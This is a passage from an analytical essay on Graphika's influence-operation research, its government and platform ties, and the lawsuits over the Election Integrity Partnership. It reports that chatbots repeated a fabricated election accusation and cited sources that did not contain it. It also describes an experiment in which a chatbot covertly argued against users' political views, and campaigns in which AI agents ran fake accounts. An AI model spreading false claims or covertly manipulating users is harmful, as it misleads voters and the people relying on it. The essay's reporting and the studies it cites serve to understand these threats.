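Graphika's largest audience figures are for a different kind of misuse, in which people seek out the product. Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, studied services that use AI to make photographs of real people look nude without their consent. In September 2023, 34 such providers received over 24 million unique visitors, according to the web traffic firm Similarweb. Together, 52 Telegram groups for these services had at least 1 million users.

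Lakatos also used data from Meltwater, a media monitoring company, to count Reddit and X posts that contained referral links to the services. The number rose about 2,400 percent, from 1,280 in 2022 to over 32,100 in 2023, even though the 2023 count stopped in the autumn. These links are advertising, some of it apparently automated, so they measure how much the sellers promoted the services. The visitor figure is better evidence of demand, though a person who visited three sites may count three times and many visitors will have bought nothing. Prices ranged from $1.99 for one credit to $299 for a package that included programmatic access, and many services gave new users a few free images.

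Lakatos attributed the growth mainly to open-source diffusion models, which let providers produce photorealistic images cheaply and meant customers didn't have to run a model themselves. Graphika counted more than 32 million visits to such sites in September 2024, but this can't be compared with the earlier count of unique visitors to show a trend. Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found that the services kept spreading and adapting between August 2025 and March 2026, despite regulation and moderation by platforms.

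Graphika's *Character Flaws*, from March 2025, looked at chatbots that users design to play a character. The researchers searched five popular platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for three kinds of harmful persona that were active at the end of January 2025. To study the personas' creators, they took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement over six months from each of eight Reddit forums and grouped those with similar meanings. They also used a network map of X accounts interested in eating disorders and self-harm.

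Graphika found over 10,000 chatbots that presented as sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, and the other four platforms had a little over 100 between them. Violent extremist and hateful personas were rare, and no platform had more than 50. Both counts depend on search terms, and creators often use coded language, so the true numbers are probably higher.

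The number of chatbots measures output, since it includes personas that nobody talks to. But the platforms also display how often people have used each one. Some of the personas in the report had tens of thousands of chats, and one on JanitorAI had 4.5 million. Graphika also found communities behind the sexualised and eating-disorder personas, whose members exchanged techniques and took requests, while the purely extremist personas seemed to be the work of individuals. AI made all three kinds easy to produce, but only the two kinds with communities became common or had enthusiasts promoting them.

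Influence operations usually lack this advantage. People do not search for articles by a Chinese state broadcaster posing as a youth magazine, so the operator has to put them in front of people who did not ask for them. Cheaper production does little to solve that problem.

### Challenges to the low-impact reading

Events in 2026 have made the conclusions of "Cheap Tricks" less certain. In September the New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had run thousands of fake accounts using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant instruction. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials described the campaigns as among the first in which agents built on Chinese open-source models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

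One of the firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and gave its agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. He also said the project was defensive research and IntelEye does not run influence campaigns, so he had good reason to play down the results. The investigation provides strong evidence of greater output but little evidence about audience. It is more worrying for detection, because if agents can pass for ordinary users, as a Georgetown researcher told the Times, investigators will find fewer of the blunders that exposed the operations in Graphika's sample.

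On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a fake video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that it drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that had posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516.

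The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation. Brandt argues that chatbots have become a new channel for laundering propaganda, because a false claim seems more authoritative when a chatbot gives it as an answer. The Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed before these products existed, has no obvious category for this. NewsGuard's test shows that the chatbots would repeat the claim, but it did not measure how many voters asked them about it.

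The best measurement of reach also concerns Storm-1516. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and they explain their method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Each story contained a word that people had almost never used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers compared the share of X posts mentioning him that contained the word before and after the story appeared. In the week after its launch, a story made up about 8 percent of posts about him on average.

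This is a much better measure than likes on the operation's own posts, because it picks up people who repeat a story without linking to its source. But it also counts people who use the word "Cartier" to mock or debunk that story, and the influencers whom the operation uses to spread it. The 11 stories were well documented and so may have been among the more successful, which means the Clemson study could overstate typical reach for much the same reason that "Cheap Tricks" could understate it. The 8 percent also doesn't measure what AI contributed. Still, Linvill's main point is a serious objection to judging operations by persuasion, because a campaign can succeed by changing what people talk about, and politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion.

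Experiments have shown that AI can persuade people who engage with it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested a method closer to covert influence. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

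Sceptics can reply that an influence operation, unlike an experiment, has to find its audience. If all 300 views of the most popular Wolf News video came from different people, and it persuaded 21% of them to change sides, as the open conversation did, it would have changed 63 minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

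The reply is convincing for Wolf News and Falsos Amigos, which had almost no audience to persuade. It is weaker for the Talarico video. If 850,000 different people saw it, a 1-point shift among them would be 8,500 people, although many of them could not vote in Texas and nobody has measured the video's effect. The reply is weaker still for chatbots, which already have an audience. Google and Microsoft are best placed to find out how many people asked about Talarico and received the false answer, but neither responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

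## Who pays Graphika, and the dispute over its independence

Graphika's website lists "Government & Defense" and "Technology & Platforms" among the industries it serves. Its public reports are often about those customers' adversaries, or about networks that those platforms have removed. These ties do not make the findings false, because whether a face in a video matches one in a catalogue of avatars does not depend on who pays the analyst. The ties matter more for which operations the firm looks for and which findings it publishes.

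### Government money

The clearest record of defence money is Inknowvation's *Advanced social network engagement effectiveness monitoring*, an entry in a database of awards that US agencies make to small companies to develop technology. The Air Force paid $48,736 for a three-month project in early 2021. Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces, paid $1,247,535 for a year's work from May 2023. Both awards went to Octant Data LLC, a New York company, but the summary of the first describes Graphika's platform by name. The two companies are evidently connected, though the entry doesn't explain how. A search for contracts under Graphika's name alone could miss these awards.

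The Air Force project was about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure investment in more than 70 countries. The company proposed to analyse how China promotes the programme online and to help the Air Force develop a "counter narrative strategy". It also offered a way to see when an information operation is "successfully penetrating key target communities". The later project, which used the war in Ukraine as its case study, was meant to help Special Operations Command measure how well it engages target audiences, and to measure adversaries' campaigns.

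The technique that exposes influence campaigns is therefore also for sale to a military that wants to run its own. This is the most serious conflict of interest in the public record, because a covert American campaign could belong to one of Graphika's customers. The awards are not evidence that Graphika helped run such a campaign.

Graphika has also received research money from the Defense Department. Graphika's *Always Innovating with the Brightest Minds* credits a multi-year grant from Minerva, the department's social science programme, for a tool that predicts which posts will go viral. The firm's partners were Cornell University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The two contracts total about $1.3 million, but we can't tell how much the firm depends on such work without knowing its revenue.

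A customer could affect what Graphika publishes without suppressing any reports. If the Air Force pays the firm's analysts to study Chinese campaigns, they will collect Chinese accounts, learn the habits of Chinese operators, and recognise the next Chinese operation more quickly than, say, a French one. Someone who read all the firm's reports would then get a distorted idea of who runs influence operations, even if every report were correct.

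### Platforms, data and staff

Graphika sells "Trust & Safety Intelligence". Trust and safety is the usual name for the teams that enforce a platform's rules. Graphika's website doesn't show which platforms buy this or what they pay. Platforms' data sharing with Graphika is better documented. They have repeatedly given it material on accounts they were removing, which is valuable because outsiders can't easily study an account once it is gone.

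The platform decides which networks to hand over and how much of each. When Twitter and Meta removed a set of pro-Western accounts in the summer of 2022, they gave Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, only part of the activity and withheld the technical details of their own investigations. The day before the researchers published, Twitter added another 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets to its dataset, so the published analysis covers only about three-quarters of the tweets in the enlarged set. Researchers who want future datasets also have a reason not to embarrass the company, for example by asking why it took years to notice the accounts.

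Declassified Australia's *THE ‘MOST EXTENSIVE COVERT PRO-WESTERN INFO OP’ ON SOCIAL MEDIA* (2022) lists the connections of Ben Nimmo: a fellowship at the Atlantic Council, an earlier job as a NATO press officer and his move from Graphika to Meta. It also wrongly says that Nimmo was at Meta when he produced a report before the 2019 British election; he was at Graphika. His career itself is not in dispute, and it is ordinary in a small field, but it means that when Meta confirms a Graphika finding, the person confirming it may have helped to make it. That happened with Spamouflage, although Meta's internal records provided new evidence.

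### "Unheard Voice" as a test

Graphika has reported on covert campaigns that served American interests, which it should have avoided if these ties decided what it published. *Unheard Voice*, which it published with the Stanford Internet Observatory on 24 August 2022, describes a series of campaigns over almost five years that praised the United States and its allies and attacked Russia, China and Iran. The researchers believed these campaigns were the most extensive case of covert pro-Western activity on social media that open-source investigators had analysed up to then.

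Twitter's original dataset held 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts. Meta's held 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an open US government messaging programme, so the researchers separated out the overt accounts and concentrated on the covert ones.

The covert campaigns used the same methods as the Russian and Chinese ones that Graphika usually reports on. They used GAN-generated faces, petitions, hashtag campaigns and made-up news outlets, including ten aimed at Central Asia. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which is a good sign of automation.

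They also did about as badly. The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert assets had more than 1,000 followers. But two Facebook videos reached hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other was a television item about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military.

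To learn who followed the covert accounts, the researchers identified 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one of them and mapped 13,946 well-connected ones. Nearly half of the map centred on Iran. Strong supporters of the Iranian government made up 17.4 percent of the whole map, and strong opponents made up 17.3 percent. Following an account doesn't show whether the supporters were being persuaded, monitoring an enemy or simply following back.

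The researchers did not name an operator. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, and Meta gave the United States. The researchers' own evidence was limited to some shared content and one account that posed as a person in Iraq but had previously claimed to work on behalf of the US military. They wrote that without technical evidence they could not assess how the overt and covert accounts were related.

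In September 2022, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had ordered the military commands that run psychological operations online to give a full account of them. That November, Meta said it had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". It later used much the same wording to link Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement. Renée DiResta, one of the report's co-authors, now describes the operations as linked to the Pentagon. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), she writes that the Pentagon's campaigns since 2022 have used advertising to reach millions of people.

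"Bad Reputation" (Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, 2022), a December report, by contrast linked an operation aimed at right-wing Americans "with high confidence" to the people behind a fake news outlet. Meta had already tied that outlet to individuals associated with past activity of Russia's Internet Research Agency. The researchers therefore had an earlier attribution to build on, as well as technical indicators. They had neither in the American case, so naming Russians and not Americans isn't clear evidence of a double standard. Graphika was just as reluctant to name the Chinese state in its early reports on Spamouflage.

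"Unheard Voice" is good evidence that Graphika's defence ties did not stop it from publishing this report, but much weaker evidence that the firm treats Western operations like any others. The strength of that second inference depends on how many Western operations Graphika has come across, which nobody outside the firm knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an even-handed firm publishes reports on 90 percent of the Western operations it comes across and a biased firm on 30 percent. If each had come across only one, the even-handed firm would be three times as likely to have published a report. If each had come across five, the biased firm would still have an 83 percent chance of publishing at least one, so a single report would be almost no evidence of even-handedness.

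Graphika would also have found it hard to stay silent, because two platforms had already removed the accounts and a university was working on the same data. A harder test of its independence would be a covert American campaign that it found by itself and published before any platform acted. Still, work on the $1.2 million contract for Special Operations Command began about eight months after the report, so exposing pro-American accounts evidently didn't end the firm's defence business.

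### The Election Integrity Partnership

The dispute over Graphika's independence became political because of its work on the 2020 US election. Graphika was one of four members of the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which tracked rumours about voting. The others were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and DFRLab.

DiResta, who helped lead the partnership from Stanford, describes how it worked in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). She was a defendant in the lawsuit that followed, so this is one side's account. Analysts, most of them undergraduates, logged each rumour as a "ticket" in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Typical rumours were about ballots found in dumpsters or votes cast by the dead. Outsiders could also send tips, and the partnership invited both the Democratic and the Republican National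 Committee to do so. If a post appeared to significantly break a platform's election rules, the analysts sometimes shared the ticket with the platform.

According to DiResta, the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time. When they did act, they mostly added a label. Almost everything they removed was a threat of violence, phishing or a fake official account.

A count made after the election found 22 million tweets about the most viral rumours, a measure of how far those rumours had spread. Critics presented this figure, the best known in the controversy, as the number of tweets the partnership got censored, but no one ever filed a complaint about most of them.

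The critics' stronger argument rests on the rule that the US government may not suppress lawful speech or get a private group to do so on its behalf. A false rumour about an election is usually lawful. America First Legal, the conservative group that brought the lawsuit, alleges that the four organisations worked closely with federal, state and local officials "to monitor and censor disfavored viewpoints". The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed records and published the tickets. In a November 2023 staff report, it quoted an email in which the head of DFRLab wrote that the partnership had been set up "at the request of DHS/CISA", the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security. If platforms acted on about a third of the tickets, a group with such connections had a lot of influence. Platforms might also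 hesitate to ignore complaints from a group they believe has the support of officials who can regulate them.

The partners reply that they were private researchers with no power over anyone, that they published their work and that the platforms made their own decisions. They trace the idea for the project to Stanford students who had been interns at CISA. DiResta adds that the published tickets contain no government demands. In one case she cites, Facebook had labelled a post hours before the partnership flagged it.

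The reply is convincing on coercion. It is less complete on whether a group in regular contact with a federal agency should have been reporting Americans' lawful posts at all. Someone could think this was unwise without thinking it was censorship. The dispute matters to readers of Graphika's reports mainly because the EIP's subject included real Americans saying what they believed, whereas most of the firm's well-known reports are about people who hide who they are.

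### What the courts decided

In the most famous case, Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials over pressure on platforms. Graphika was not a defendant. In July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal court in Louisiana barred much of the government from communicating with the companies. The case reached the Supreme Court as Murthy v. Missouri, and in 2024 the court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials' conduct caused their injuries. It did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Three justices dissented. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes their dissent, which concerns officials and posts about COVID-19, as describing "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials.

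The states and the federal government settled in March 2026. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the agreement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from coercing social media companies into removing content. Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reports that the government admitted no wrongdoing. The decree lasts ten years and covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and official posts by the two states. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, called the settlement a historic victory, and the subtitle of his *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) incorrectly says it concluded that the government censored Americans.

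One suit, Hines v. Stamos, did name Graphika. America First Legal filed it in May 2023 for Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included all four EIP partners or their parent institutions. The suit also covered the Virality Project, a related effort on rumours about COVID-19 vaccines.

The case went to Doughty, who might have been expected to sympathise with the plaintiffs. He let their lawyers demand documents, then dismissed the suit on 1 July 2026. He agreed with the defendants that "discovery has confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the projects had coerced any platform to censor the plaintiffs. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which firmly supports the researchers, quotes his finding that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" in Hines's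 case.

Hines appealed without Hoft. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 24 November. The Democratic National Committee had sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and posts, including one in which Hines urged people to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public health emergency. Facebook moderated her page a day later, but the judges saw no evidence of a connection. An analyst had marked her posts as outside the project's scope, no message to Facebook mentioned her, and Facebook took no action on the post the committee had sent.

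Both sides can cite this episode, because a political party tried to get a lawful post about public health into a system meant for election rumours, and the system rejected it.

As of early December 2026, no court has found that Graphika or its partners censored anyone. The courts ruled on standing and jurisdiction, so they have not approved everything the EIP did either. The conservative group Judicial Watch sued separately for records of CISA's contacts with the EIP. Its request for documents named Graphika, but the group did not sue the company.

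Defending the litigation cost Stanford millions, and the university closed the Internet Observatory, Graphika's partner on "Unheard Voice". Techdirt reports that many of the researchers have cut back their work or changed jobs. The litigation, like Graphika's customers, could also influence what the firm studies, because a company that has spent three years in court over American speech has an obvious reason to study only foreigners.

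### Checks a reader can make

Readers can check a report most easily when it names the accounts or links to archived copies; otherwise they have to trust the firm's description. "Unheard Voice" links to archived pages and names several of the fake outlets. When it came out, some of the Central Asian accounts were still active on Telegram and two Russian platforms, so anyone could look at them directly.

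Confirmation by others helps if they had their own evidence. Meta confirmed to The Record that it had removed the network described in "Unheard Voice". This establishes that the removal happened, but it doesn't count as a second investigation because Meta had supplied part of the data. Confirmation is stronger when a rival group reaches the same conclusion from different data.

A reader can also look for findings that go against Graphika's commercial interest. "Cheap Tricks" played down a threat that the firm is paid to monitor. Another such finding came in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots in political communities around Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's supporters and the British party Reform UK. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views. Facciani (2026)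 notes in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that Ukraine's president repeated the story.

In Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, John Kelly traced the story mainly to a chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic. The chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine and is unrelated to accounts on X.

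Kelly then checked posting in the AfD-related communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The total fell by 4 percent, while over the previous 11 weeks the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent.

The post count normally varies so much that it can rule out a collapse but not the loss of a small group of bots. If Russian accounts wrote 5 percent of the posts and all those accounts stopped posting, the total would hardly look unusual. The number of active accounts is better evidence because it fell by only 15, and Graphika also found that the communities had kept their heaviest posters. Neither figure shows how many accounts are Russian, since operators who don't depend on Yandex would have carried on.

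The rebuttal went against Graphika's interest in one way, since the company sells protection from Russian influence operations and could have let millions of people go on believing that Russian bots had filled their feeds. It was also good publicity, and the page invites readers to book a product demonstration. Readers don't have to rely on Graphika's motives here, because there is other evidence. Gilbert (2026), in *Fact check*, written for the German broadcaster DW, found significant inconsistencies in a viral graph about the AfD and no evidence for the claim. Crosscheck's *London Economic* (2026) reports that every research team tracking actual influence accounts had found no significant decline.
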